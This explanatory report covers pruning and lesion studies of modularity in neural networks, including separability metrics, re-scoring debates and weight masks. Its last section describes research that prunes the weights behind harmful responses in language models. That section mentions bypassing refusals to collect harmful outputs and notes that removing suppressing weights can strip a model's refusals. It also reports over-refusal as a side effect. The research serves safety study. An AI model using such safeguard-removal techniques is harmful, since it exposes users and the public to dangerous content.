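# Is modularity in neural networks a matter of degree? What pruning by different amounts shows

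## What it means for a trained network to have modules

Modularity is the extent to which a system divides into parts that do separate work. The internal structure of an artificial neural network, the kind of program that underlies language models, comes from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. Because nobody designs that structure by hand, researchers have to discover afterwards whether the network has separate parts for arithmetic and grammar, for example, or uses the same parts for both. They often do this by deliberately damaging the network and recording which abilities suffer.

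### Networks, units and lesions

A neural network receives an input, such as a sentence, as a list of numbers. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies these numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. The layer passes its activations to the next layer, which repeats the process. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over many examples, to reduce the network's error.

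Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which carries information from earlier words to the current one, so that a verb can agree with a subject several words back. A feed-forward layer, or MLP block, then processes each word position separately through many neurons. Both kinds of layer add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which every later layer reads. Any layer can therefore influence any later one, so the architecture has no obvious division into modules.

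Whether the parts of a network are separate depends on what counts as a part. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five fairly small language models that have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 feed-forward neurons. In this report, a "unit" is any part that a researcher can remove, whether a single weight, a neuron or an attention head.

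Pruning means removing units from a trained network, usually by setting them to zero. Engineers developed it to make networks smaller and faster, but it also serves as a lesion experiment, of a kind neurologists can observe in people only after strokes and accidents. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, explain that if a model can no longer recall a country's capital after someone sets a neuron to zero, that neuron played a role in recalling capitals. They also give the main reason for caution, which is that activations are seldom exactly zero in normal use, so a zeroed neuron may feed later layers values unlike any that occurred in training, and these unfamiliar values may cause the damage. Researchers can reduce the problem by substituting the neuron's average activation, or its activation on a different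 input. Even so, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) treats a lesion's effects as the results of a controlled stress test, which doesn't show what the missing component normally does.

### Wiring and division of labour

The reference page *Modularity* on the discussion forum LessWrong defines modularity as the extent to which a system divides into clusters. The definition doesn't specify whether clusters are identified by their connections or by the jobs they do.

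Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's neurons divide into groups with dense connections within them and sparse connections between them. The usual measure, Q, compares the number of connections within groups with the number expected if connections were shuffled at random. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a very simple network with two halves of 100 neurons each. Each half is fully connected internally, and a fraction p of the possible connections between the halves exist. The network's Q is ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p), which ranges from 0 when every connection between the halves exists to ½ when none does.

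Functional modularity is the degree to which different tasks depend on different units, wherever those units are. In the same experiment, each half received an image of one handwritten digit, and the network had to report one digit or the other depending on whether the two matched in being odd or even. The halves could have divided the work, with each reading its own digit and passing on a single bit, but mostly they did not. At Q = 0.35, which by the formula means that about 18 per cent of the cross-links are in place, the halves could show little or no specialisation. Two of the three measures of specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where fewer than 1 per cent of the cross-links are in place. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used halves of 25 neurons and again found only weak specialisation at Q above 0.4.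 These are toy networks, but they show that divided labour can't be inferred from grouped wiring.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to do two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each but no division in the layers between them. They then froze the weights and trained an on/off switch for each one, leaving on only those needed for one of the sums. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum from 100 to 2 per cent and left the second at 100. Removing the weights for the second sum cut accuracy on that sum to 2 per cent and left the first at 99. Both sums are the same operation, so the network had in effect learned addition twice, and its functional modules do not correspond to two different skills.

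Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which one lesion harms task A but spares task B, and another does the reverse. Researchers have long treated it as evidence for separate modules in the brain, but it is not proof. *Double dissociation without modularity* describes a double dissociation between reading concrete and abstract words in a damaged artificial network that had no separate module for each.

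Different functions in a large language model can also rely on different neurons within the same layers. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, located the neurons that matter most for language and for formal, physical and social reasoning in six models. All four sets were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, though language neurons were also present in early ones. Within the shared layers, the sets consisted largely of different neurons. Such a model would therefore look more modular when examined neuron by neuron than layer by layer.

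### What a task needs and what is enough for it

A unit is necessary for a task if removing it harms the task. A set of units is sufficient if the network can still do the task when everything outside the set is turned off. Researchers call such a set a circuit, and according to Hanna and colleagues, it usually makes up no more than about 5 per cent of the model.

When a network has redundant units, a unit can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. Suppose two neurons each store the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Either is enough, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will find that neither removal affects the network's answer. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes more generally that when circuits overlap in function, a unit may affect the behaviour only after the primary circuit has been removed. Pruning tests whether units are necessary, but it cannot by itself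 show that the removed units could have done the task alone.

The two tests can also support different conclusions about the same network. Hanna and colleagues found circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement, and five drew on reasoning or knowledge. The circuits for the language-form tasks overlapped little with one another, which counts against a single grammar module. Yet these circuits performed better on each other's tasks than on the other five. The tests' results can agree, at least in networks built to encourage it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits in transformers trained to keep few connections. These circuits could do a task alone, and removing them severely impaired it. They were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in ordinary models of comparable quality.

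Neither property makes a unit specific to one task. A unit may be necessary for arithmetic only because it is necessary for every task. Li and Subramani found this with whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did, or by 5.4 points more under a different method of scoring importance. When the units were single neurons in the same models, removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit did.

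### The sharp picture and the graded picture

Take two tasks, A and B. For each unit, let a be the harm to A when that unit goes and b the harm to B. The unit's specificity can then be written as (a − b)/(a + b), a ratio of the same form as the one Béna and Goodman use to score the halves of their network. It equals 1 for a unit that only A uses, −1 for a unit that only B uses, and 0 for a unit on which both depend equally. (Units that neither task uses drop out.)

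If modules are sharply defined, these values cluster. Each unit belongs to A, to B or to a common pool that both tasks need, and few units fall in between. The boundaries of a module lie in the gaps between clusters, so two researchers using somewhat different methods should draw them in roughly the same place.

If modularity is a matter of degree, the values spread over the whole range. One unit does 90% of its work for A, another 80%, and another slightly over 50%, with no gap to mark where a module ends. A researcher can still choose a cut-off of 80% and call the units above it "the A module", but 70% would be just as defensible and would give a larger module.

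*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reserves the word "modular" for systems with very pronounced functional specialisation, which makes modularity a matter of degree by definition. Csordás and colleagues also treat specialisation as a continuous quantity. These choices about measurement don't show that modularity in the networks themselves is graded, because a continuous scale can also measure something that changes in steps.

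The dispute over modularity is older than language models. In *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, a paper on brain damage, Goldberg (1995) complained that his field built its theories on strong dissociations, in which rare patients lose one ability and keep a neighbouring one whole. He argued that the far more numerous patients with weak dissociations pointed to a cortex in which functions shade into one another along its surface. His complaint about sampling also applies to pruning, where researchers may be tempted to report the pair of tasks that pruning separates most cleanly. His spatial account applies less well, because neurons in a feed-forward layer have no neighbours in his sense. Reordering them, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged. For a network, "graded" therefore has to refer to the proportions in which units contribute to tasks.

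### Three things that can be graded

So far "graded" has described single units. It also often describes how separable two tasks are, or how modular a network is overall, and these properties can vary independently.

Specificity is a property of a single unit with respect to two tasks, whereas separability is a property of the pair of tasks and measures how far one can be removed from the network without loss on the other. Suppose that 100 units contribute equally to task A, that 30 of them serve only A while the other 70 also serve task B, and that performance falls in proportion to the units lost. Removing the 30 units lowers performance on A by 30 per cent and leaves B intact, but any further damage to A also harms B. If 60 of the units served only A, the figure would be 60 per cent. Separability can therefore take almost any value even when every unit is either entirely specific to A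 or fully shared.

Suppose eleven units are arranged in a row. The first contributes 1 to task A and nothing to task B, the second contributes 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, and the contributions keep shifting by a tenth until the last unit, which contributes only to B. Specificity therefore changes evenly along the row, and each task has a total support of 5.5. Removing the first two units takes 1.9 from A, more than a third of its support, and 0.1 from B, less than 2 per cent. If a task collapses once it has lost a third of its support, this removal makes A collapse and leaves B practically unaffected. A and B are almost perfectly separable, even though the row has no module boundary.

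Two functions can also be easier to separate in one direction than in the other. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) removed neurons selective for Chinese or for English from 17 language models. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but only 5 clearly showed both this effect and the matching effect for English.

The modularity of a whole network depends on many pairs of tasks. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) suggests that if capabilities separate at the level of neurons, modularity inside the model can follow, but one separable pair is weak evidence for a claim about a whole network. If ten tasks form two families of five, and tasks separate completely between families but not at all within them, then 25 of the 45 pairs are separable. A score based on the share of separable pairs would be about 56 per cent, although no single pair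 is a matter of degree. The same is true of structural modularity. In Béna and Goodman's network, each link between the halves either exists or does not, but Q still varies smoothly from 0 to ½.

In a March 2023 report on LessWrong, Nicky Pochinkov described attempts to prune language models so that they lose the ability to write code but keep their other abilities. The report explains that it prunes in small steps because "backup" parts often take over from the ones just removed. It also remarks in passing that pruning by different amounts shows separability to be somewhat of a continuous scale. Taken literally, that is a claim about pairs of tasks. The report separately supposes that a model's components fall along a continuum. This is a claim about specificity, and the row of eleven units shows that it needs separate evidence.

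A third view is that a skill is a pattern across many units, not located in individual ones, and that any one unit's share in the pattern means little. A possible reason is that networks store more features than they have neurons (superposition). *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) leans toward this view. It finds that language models acquire skills largely through interactions across regions of the network, and it recommends working with this distributed learning rather than using rigid modular interventions.

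## How a pruning sweep is run and read

In a pruning sweep, a researcher removes more and more of a trained network and measures, after each removal, how well it still does two tasks. The aim is to destroy performance on one, the target task, while preserving it on the other, the retained task. *Dissecting Language Models*, by Nicholas Pochinkov and Nandi Schoots, describes such a procedure. Its main target task was predicting computer code, and its retained task was predicting ordinary text.

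### From two datasets to one score

The procedure defines a task only by a dataset, so it can't target an ability that no dataset neatly captures. The two researchers used code in many programming languages from GitHub as the target and the Pile, a large collection of general text, as the retained task. About a tenth of the Pile is itself code, so they filtered out the texts labelled as coming from GitHub. Some code probably remained, and they expect that a stricter filter would have made the tasks look slightly more separable. They also tested a more similar pair, Python against code in general, and, for image classifiers, birds against everything else.

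They then ran the intact model on 100,000 predictions of the next token (a word or a piece of one) and recorded how active each neuron was. They had tried samples of 1,000 to a million predictions, and larger samples made the pruning more precise but proportionally slower. They chose neurons to remove from either the feed-forward layers or the attention heads. They left alone the tables that translate between words and numbers at the two ends of the model, because damage there could block particular words in every kind of text.

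Most neurons are at or near zero on most inputs. If zero is a neuron's resting value, its departures from zero on a dataset give a rough idea of how much the model uses it there. *Dissecting Language Models* measures those departures in four ways. Write z for the neuron's activation on one token, z̄ for its mean activation over the dataset, and N for the number of tokens:

- activation frequency = (number of tokens with z > 0) / N
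- mean absolute activation = (1/N) · Σ |z|
- root mean square = √[(1/N) · Σ z²]
- standard deviation = √[(1/N) · Σ (z − z̄)²]

Two imaginary neurons show how much measures of importance can disagree. One has an activation of 0 on nine tokens out of ten and 5 on the tenth. The other has an activation of 0.5 on every token. Both have a mean absolute activation of 0.5. By frequency, the second neuron is ten times as important as the first (1 against 0.1), but by root mean square, the first is about three times as important as the second (1.58 against 0.5). The second neuron's standard deviation is zero because its activation never varies. The rationale for using this measure is that a constant activation carries no information about the input.

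The choice of measure made little difference in some models and a substantial difference in others. Mean absolute activation was the most reliable, so it became the default. Activation frequency is not useful inside attention heads, because no function there turns negative values into zeros. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text, and adds four such measures together.

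Each neuron now has two importance values, one per dataset, and the procedure divides one by the other:

score = importance for the target task / (importance for the retained task + ε)

The small constant ε only prevents division by zero. Without it, a score of r corresponds to a specificity of (r − 1)/(r + 1), so ranking neurons by score is the same as ranking them by specificity, with activity used as a proxy for the harm that removal would do. The score does not reflect how large the importances are. A neuron with importance 0.02 for code and 0.01 for text scores 2 and ranks above a neuron with importance 3 for code and 2 for text, which scores 1.5. The top-ranked neurons may therefore include some that hardly matter to either task.

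### Cutting and measuring

Pruning starts with the highest-scoring neurons. In the main experiments, each step removed 2 per cent of the feed-forward neurons, so fifty steps removed them all. To delete a neuron, the researchers set its incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias (a constant added to its input) to zero. They also tried a gentler method that kept the neuron's average activation, but it did not work well in early tests on attention neurons.

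Setting a neuron's signal to zero is convenient, but the amount of damage varies. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats each removal as a dose. How far the removal shifts the neuron's signal depends on what the neuron was doing on that input, so the same operation can be a large dose on one prompt and a small one on another.

After each cut, the researchers test the pruned model on both datasets. Their main measure is accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is right. Before pruning, Meta's OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters gets about 70 per cent of code tokens right and 51 per cent of general ones, so each score has to be divided by its starting value before the two can be compared. Accuracy also includes many easy guesses, such as line breaks, commas and the word "the", so a variant skips the 50 most common tokens. On that variant,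 the pruning looks slightly more selective. The researchers also measure perplexity, which uses the probability the model gives to the correct token, so it can reveal damage even when the top guess stays the same.

The researchers then rerun the pruned model on the two datasets, compute new importance values, rank the remaining neurons and remove the next 2 per cent. For their analysis, they repeat this until no neurons are left. Someone who wanted to use the pruned model would stop earlier, for instance when performance on the retained task had fallen as far as they could accept.

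### Scoring once or after every cut

In one-shot pruning, the researcher ranks the neurons once, on the intact network, and removes the whole chosen amount in a single cut. A one-shot sweep makes a separate cut for each amount: the top 2 per cent of the original ranking, then the top 4 per cent, then the top 6. Iterative pruning starts with the same 2 per cent, so the two methods can differ only from the second step onwards.

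One reason for scoring again, according to *Dissecting Language Models*, is that backup parts seem to take over from removed ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed from language models recalling facts, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text, although the repair was imperfect and noisy. A neuron might be nearly idle on code in the intact model and start to help with code only after others are removed. A one-shot ranking would put it near the bottom because its original score is low, but a new ranking can identify it once it becomes active.

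Even without backups, pruning an early layer changes the activations in later layers, which work on its output, so a ranking based on the old activations may no longer hold. *Unlearning Noise in PINNs* (2026), which prunes networks that solve physical equations, re-scores the neurons after every step for this reason.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on at all. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. They weakened the signal in these neurons by stages and then reversed it, rather than deleting the neurons. A backup that switches on after a failure should respond only once the signal has changed past some point. But of 81 components later in the models, 68 responded in proportion to the change in the signal. Straight lines fitted to the responses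 at three signal levels also predicted the responses at levels in between fairly well. Most of these components, 52 of the 68, counteracted the main neurons, even in the intact model. On this account, the apparent repair happens because these components counteract the main neurons less as the signal weakens.

The dispute affects what a sweep reveals about a network, but there is reason to re-score components either way. Removing some components changes what others contribute to the task, whether those others switch on or merely stop pushing in the opposite direction, and scores from the intact network don't reliably reflect that change.

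The reasons for re-scoring are clearer than the size of its benefit. *Dissecting Language Models* calls the performance of iterative pruning "slightly better" but doesn't give a single figure for the difference. An appendix compares the two methods on the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, counting a prediction as correct if the right token is among the model's ten most likely. One-shot pruning did slightly better early in the sweep, by a margin close to statistical error. Late in the sweep, removing more neurons with one-shot pruning improved the model's performance on code, which the pruning was meant to destroy. In this comparison, the advantage of re-scoring therefore appeared in the late steps, after most of the damage of interest had been done. One-shot pruning is also quicker, since it needs one round of activation statistics and the full iterative sweep needs fifty.

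Engineers who prune networks to make them smaller have compared the two methods more thoroughly. Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot vs. Iterative*, found that one-shot pruning worked better for removing a small share of a network and iterative pruning for removing a large share. However, they retrained the network after each cut, which a sweep has to avoid. During retraining, the surviving units could relearn the lost task, so the sweep would measure how well the network recovers as well as how it was organised. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) is closer to a sweep in this respect. It re-scores the neurons after each removal but leaves the remaining weights untouched.

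Evidence from unlearning, which aims to make a model forget something, does not clearly support re-scoring either. *PruneForget* (2026), a method for vision models, gained nothing from extra rounds of pruning, but the test kept total computation fixed, so each round used less.

The size of the steps is a separate choice. Janusz and colleagues distinguish a constant schedule, which removes the same number of units every time, from a geometric one, which removes a fixed share of whatever remains. After fifty steps of 2 per cent, a constant schedule has removed the whole layer, while a geometric one has left 0.98⁵⁰ of it, or about 36 per cent. Geometric steps usually gave better results for compression, but they are less suited to a sweep. They become finer as the network becomes more damaged, whereas a sweep needs the most detail at the beginning, when the most specialised units are removed.

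### Scoring single weights

Activity is an indirect guide to importance, because a very active neuron can still have little effect on the answer, for example if its outgoing weights are tiny. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of individual weights directly. They target a model's ability to produce harmful responses while trying to keep the model generally useful.

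They begin with pairs of harmful requests and responses, which they obtain by first disabling the model's refusals. For each pair, the loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response, so a less likely response means a higher loss. The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight W changes. The score of a weight is the average, over all the pairs, of

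W · ∂L/∂W

Setting a weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by roughly −W · ∂L/∂W, which is the score with its sign reversed. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful response less likely. Weights with negative scores therefore support the target behaviour, and those with positive scores suppress it.

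Orgad and colleagues keep the sign of each score because ranking weights by size of score alone would prune both kinds together, and removing the suppressing weights makes a model more harmful. They use that effect elsewhere to remove a model's refusals. Scoring takes little computation, since one forward and one backward pass through the network give the score of every weight. The scores are only approximate, because the method assumes the loss changes linearly and considers each weight alone, so two redundant weights can both have scores near zero.

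The score says nothing yet about the retained task. Orgad and colleagues score every weight a second time, on ordinary requests and responses, and this time they ignore the sign. A weight with a large influence on ordinary answers is worth protecting whichever way the influence goes, and they consider the sign less trustworthy here. They take the top fraction q of the weights from the harmful ranking and the top fraction p from the ordinary one, and prune only the weights that are in the first set and not in the second:

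S(p, q) = S_target(q) − S_retained(p)

The minus sign means taking one set away from the other, so a weight on the protected list is never pruned, however much the target depends on it. This rule is stricter than the ratio in *Dissecting Language Models*, which can prune a neuron that is fairly important for the retained task if it is important enough for the target. If the two tasks share most of their important weights, the set difference may leave little to prune.

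Raising q makes more weights candidates for removal, and raising p protects more of them. The researchers choose the setting that keeps the highest accuracy on a set of trivia questions while bringing harmfulness below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting pruned model is enough to show that harmful responses can fall a long way with little loss of accuracy, but not to compare how separable they are in different models. For that comparison, Orgad and colleagues vary the amount of pruning, because they regard separability as a property of the whole trade-off between the two tasks. A separable target falls steeply before the retained task suffers much, whereas if the two are entangled, any reduction in one brings a proportionate loss in the other.

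### The pruning trajectory

Each step of a sweep produces two scores, one for each task. The pruning trajectory is the plot of these pairs, with the retained task on the horizontal axis and the target task on the vertical axis. It starts in the top right corner, where the network does both tasks as well as it did before pruning, and ends in the bottom left corner, where it does neither.

With perfectly selective pruning, the trajectory would run straight down the right-hand edge and then left along the bottom. In a network whose functions are less cleanly separated, an idealised trajectory drops steeply at first, while pruning removes neurons that serve little besides the target. It then bends left as the removed neurons increasingly matter to the retained task, and ends nearly flat because no target performance is left to lose. *Dissecting Language Models* plots the performance lost instead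 of the performance remaining, so its trajectories start at the bottom left, and the selective ones lie above the diagonal.

Along the diagonal, pruning hurts both tasks equally. Random pruning will follow it only if the two tasks are equally fragile. If code is more fragile, random pruning will hurt code more than text, and part of a targeted sweep's apparent selectivity will come from that fragility rather than from where the code neurons are. The baseline for a targeted sweep should therefore be a control run that removes the same number of neurons at random, not the diagonal. In *Dissecting Language Models*, the best result of random pruning depended on which task was the target. When general text was the target and code was the task to retain, some methods for pruning attention neurons did worse than random pruning.

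For single weights, a purely random control can be too weak, since weights differ greatly in size and a random draw may consist mostly of small ones. Orgad and colleagues therefore match their random set to the targeted set. They sort the weights in each matrix into 20 bands by size and draw as many from each band as the targeted set has there, excluding the targeted weights themselves. If the targeted set still does more damage to the target task, neither the size of its weights nor their spread across layers can explain the difference.

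Pochinkov also proposed a way to condense a trajectory into one number. Scale both axes so that the intact network is at 1, take the area under the trajectory, and double it. The diagonal has half the unit square beneath it, so its doubled area is 1. Then

separability percentage = 100 × |1 − area|

A trajectory along the diagonal scores 0. One that goes straight down the right-hand edge has no area beneath it and scores 100. If the researcher swaps the tasks but not the axes, perfect selectivity produces a doubled area of 2, which also scores 100 because of the absolute value. The formula compares every trajectory with the diagonal rather than the random control, so a difference in fragility can raise or lower the percentage.

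*Dissecting Language Models* mostly uses another summary, the largest difference between the two losses at any step. This depends on a single step, whereas the area depends on every step, including the late ones, when the network is barely useful for any task.

### What a graded network would score

Two imaginary networks illustrate what the percentage measures. In both, performance on a task equals the share of that task's total importance still in the network, and the scores rank the units correctly.

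In the sharp network, half of the units serve only the target task and the other half only the retained task. Pruning removes the target task's units first, so performance on the target task falls to 0 before performance on the retained task starts to drop from 100 per cent. The area is 0 and the separability is 100 per cent.

The evenly graded network is a continuous version of the earlier row of eleven units. Its units lie along a line from 0 to 1, and a unit at position x contributes x to the target and 1 − x to the retained task. The score x/(1 − x) is highest near 1, so pruning starts at that end. After it removes a fraction f of the units, those between 0 and 1 − f remain. On a graph, the contributions to the target form a triangle that rises from 0 to 1. Pruning leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape, with sides 1 − f times as long, so the target keeps (1 − f)² of its performance.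 The contributions to the retained task form a triangle that falls from 1 to 0. Pruning cuts off a corner with sides f times as long, so that task keeps 1 − f² of its performance.

| Fraction pruned | Graded network: target | Graded network: retained | Sharp network: target | Sharp network: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | 96% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 36% | 0% | 40% |

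After a fifth of the units are pruned, the two networks are hard to tell apart. In both, the target task has lost more than a third of its performance and the retained task almost none. The difference is clear only after half the units are pruned, when the graded network has lost a quarter of its performance on the retained task and still has a quarter left on the target task.

To find the area for the graded network, divide it into thin vertical strips. When f grows by a small amount df, the retained task falls by 2f · df, which is the width of a strip, and its height is the target's performance, (1 − f)². Adding up the strips from f = 0 to f = 1 gives

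∫ (1 − f)² · 2f df = 1/6

Doubling that gives 1/3, so the separability is 67 per cent. A network with no boundary anywhere in it therefore gets two-thirds of the maximum score. For comparison, the best figures Pochinkov reported for code against general text were about 65 to 75 per cent. The other summary gives the graded network a lower score. The difference between the two losses is 2f(1 − f), which peaks at 50 percentage points when f = 0.5, against 100 for the sharp network.

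A network with sharp groups can also score 67 per cent if one of the groups is a common pool. Suppose a share e of each task's importance lies in units that serve only that task, and the rest lies in a pool of units that serve both equally. Pruning first removes the target's own units, which takes the target down to 1 − e without affecting the retained task. It then removes the shared units, and the two tasks fall together until the target reaches 0 and the retained task reaches e. The area under this path is a triangle of size (1 − e)²/2, so the separability is 100 × [1 − (1 − e)²]. With e at about 0.42, this is 67 per cent, the same as for the graded network. The trajectories still differ in shape. This one has a corner where the target's own units run out and another where the pool does, while the graded network's trajectory curves smoothly throughout.

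## The case for separable mechanisms

On the sharp view of modularity, some units serve only one task, so removing exactly those units should destroy the network's ability to do that task and leave the rest of the network working. Two studies of individual weights provide strong evidence that this can happen. Weights may be a better place to look than neurons because, as Csordás and colleagues point out, a neuron can be little more than a wire. Two tasks may use the same neuron but different weights, and a study of neurons would miss that separation.

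### Masks over frozen weights

Csordás and colleagues froze a network's weights and trained a mask over them, which is a set of on/off switches, one for each weight. Each switch started with a 0.9 probability of being on, and training on examples of a single task changed only these probabilities. A penalty pushed all the probabilities down, so a switch stayed on only if the task needed its weight. The masks could not scale weights, because scaling might have changed what the network computed.

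A finished mask marks a set of weights that can do the task without the others. The researchers tested whether other tasks also depend on these weights by inverting the mask, which switches off the marked weights and turns on the rest. If the network then fails at the first task but can still do a second, only the first depends on the marked weights.

This test produced the near-perfect split between the sums a + b and c + d in a recurrent network. In feedforward networks, which process an input in a single pass, removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on it to 20 per cent and left the second at 94. Removing the weights for the second sum had much the same effect in reverse. But the two sums had separate inputs and outputs, which could have kept their weights apart anyway. The researchers therefore also trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and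 outputs for both operations and an extra signal to select one. In the feedforward network, removing the addition weights cut accuracy on addition to 13 per cent and on multiplication to 69. Removing the multiplication weights, which were about 3.8 times as numerous, left both at 20 per cent or less. In the recurrent network, either removal ruined both operations. Csordás and colleagues see some tendency to specialise in these results but call the separation limited.

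Image classifiers gave better support to the idea of sharply separable mechanisms, even though every class of image enters through the same inputs. The researchers trained one mask on all ten classes of a standard image dataset and another with one class left out. Weights that the first mask kept and the second dropped were needed only for the missing class. The researchers left the output layer's connections for that class intact, so any damage would be to the detection of visual features. Without these weights, performance on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 per cent in a simple network and by up to almost 100 per cent in a much deeper one, while performance on the other classes barely fell. The simple network then tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, probably because pictures of all three often have a blue background.

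Csordás and colleagues also looked for reuse, where a network uses the same weights whenever it does the same job, but they seldom found it. One network learned to read several versions of a set of handwritten digits, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. Only the first layer had to change between versions, but when the network had capacity to spare, it shared less than 20 per cent of its weights between them. Other networks translated commands such as "jump twice" into moves. The researchers trained these on every kind of command, then trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself. In one network, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for jumping, and accuracy on combinations such as "jump twice" fell. The network had apparently learned when to output a jump from particular patterns of words rather than from a general rule.

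Across these experiments, the modules depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on what the network was computing. Whether a set of weights was needed for only one sum also depended on which other connections were left on. When the researchers inverted the masks in the hidden layers of the double-addition networks but left every input and output connection on, accuracy stayed at around 90 per cent on both sums, including the one whose weights they had removed. The hidden layers seem to have contained spare subnetworks that could also do the sum, as long as their connections to the inputs and outputs were intact.

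A method that finds little sharing might be bad at detecting it. To check, Csordás and colleagues edited a network so that its hidden layers received identical signals for both sums, and the two masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers. In a separate check on image classifiers, pairs of masks trained for the same task overlapped by about 93 per cent.

### Removing harmful responses from language models

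Orgad and colleagues looked for separable weights in much larger networks and for a less clearly defined ability. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but people can bypass the refusals. The researchers wanted to know whether the ability to produce harmful responses depends on its own weights. In a February 2026 talk, Orgad said the ability could be "entangled" with others, so that nobody can remove it separately, or "compressed" into weights that can be removed without much other damage.

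The main experiments used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion, all trained to follow instructions. The researchers scored the weights for harmful responses using 412 harmful requests and each model's own responses to them. They identified the weights to protect using 412 ordinary instructions and answers from a version of the public Alpaca dataset without safety-related examples. They then tested the pruned models on a separate collection of requests about malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violation and adult content, after bypassing refusals in several ways. A classifier scored each response from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and whether the response gave specific, relevant information, so a model that stopped refusing but rambled would score low.

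Pruning about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of a model's parameters sharply reduced harmful responses. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. In one set of tests, Llama's harmfulness score fell from 0.55 to 0.04 and the smaller Qwen model's from 0.17 to almost zero. Both models lost about 4 percentage points on trivia questions, and 4 or 5 on a set of reasoning and language tests. The largest loss was in following instructions, partly because the pruned models refused too often.

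Increased refusal can't explain the whole effect. When a stronger bypass disabled the refusals themselves, the pruned models often answered harmful requests with repetitive or meaningless text, although Orgad says they stayed coherent on other subjects. The reduction was less complete with this bypass. On the separate test requests, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models still scored 0.13 and 0.46.

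Two controls support the claim that these particular weights matter. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size barely changed harmful responses or ordinary ability. The researchers also kept the top-ranked weights and pruned the same number ranked just below them. This reduced harmful responses too, but less than pruning the top set did. The difference was modest in Llama and large in the Qwen models. If the top set were a complete module with a sharp boundary, pruning the next weights down should have had no effect. The result suggests either that the cut-off fell inside the module or that importance declines gradually down the ranking.

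The separation from harmless abilities was also incomplete. Orgad and colleagues asked the models harmless questions about finance, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2 per cent of these questions before pruning and 70 per cent afterwards. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the 14-billion-parameter model now apologised first in 73 per cent of cases and the larger one in 46 per cent. The researchers expected this damage because they think that what the models have learned to refuse shapes which weights produce harmful responses.

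### One set of weights for many kinds of harm

Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to prune by scoring them on one category of harm, then measured the effect on another. They discarded any request that belonged to both categories, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Pruning weights chosen from a single category substantially reduced harmful responses in almost all the others. If pruning removed only a collection of unrelated topics, there would be no reason to expect weights scored on malware to affect hate speech.

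The researchers also compared the sets of weights directly using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights in both sets by the number in at least one. It is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. The sets for different harms overlapped a good deal, whereas the set for a harm had almost no overlap with a control set chosen from trivia questions. This overlap between harms fits the idea of a skill better than the separate sums in Csordás and colleagues' networks do, because the same weights serve requests that have little in common on the surface.

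Orgad and colleagues next separated the production of harmful text from three other abilities: refusing a harmful request, explaining why it is harmful, and detecting that it is harmful. Pruning the weights for production left the models able to refuse, and pruning the weights for refusal left them able to produce harmful text. They describe this as a double dissociation. The four sets of weights also overlapped very little, with pairwise Jaccard indices below 0.033. For production and refusal, the low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms because the rule for choosing the two sets made overlap almost impossible, but the behavioural result doesn't depend on that rule.

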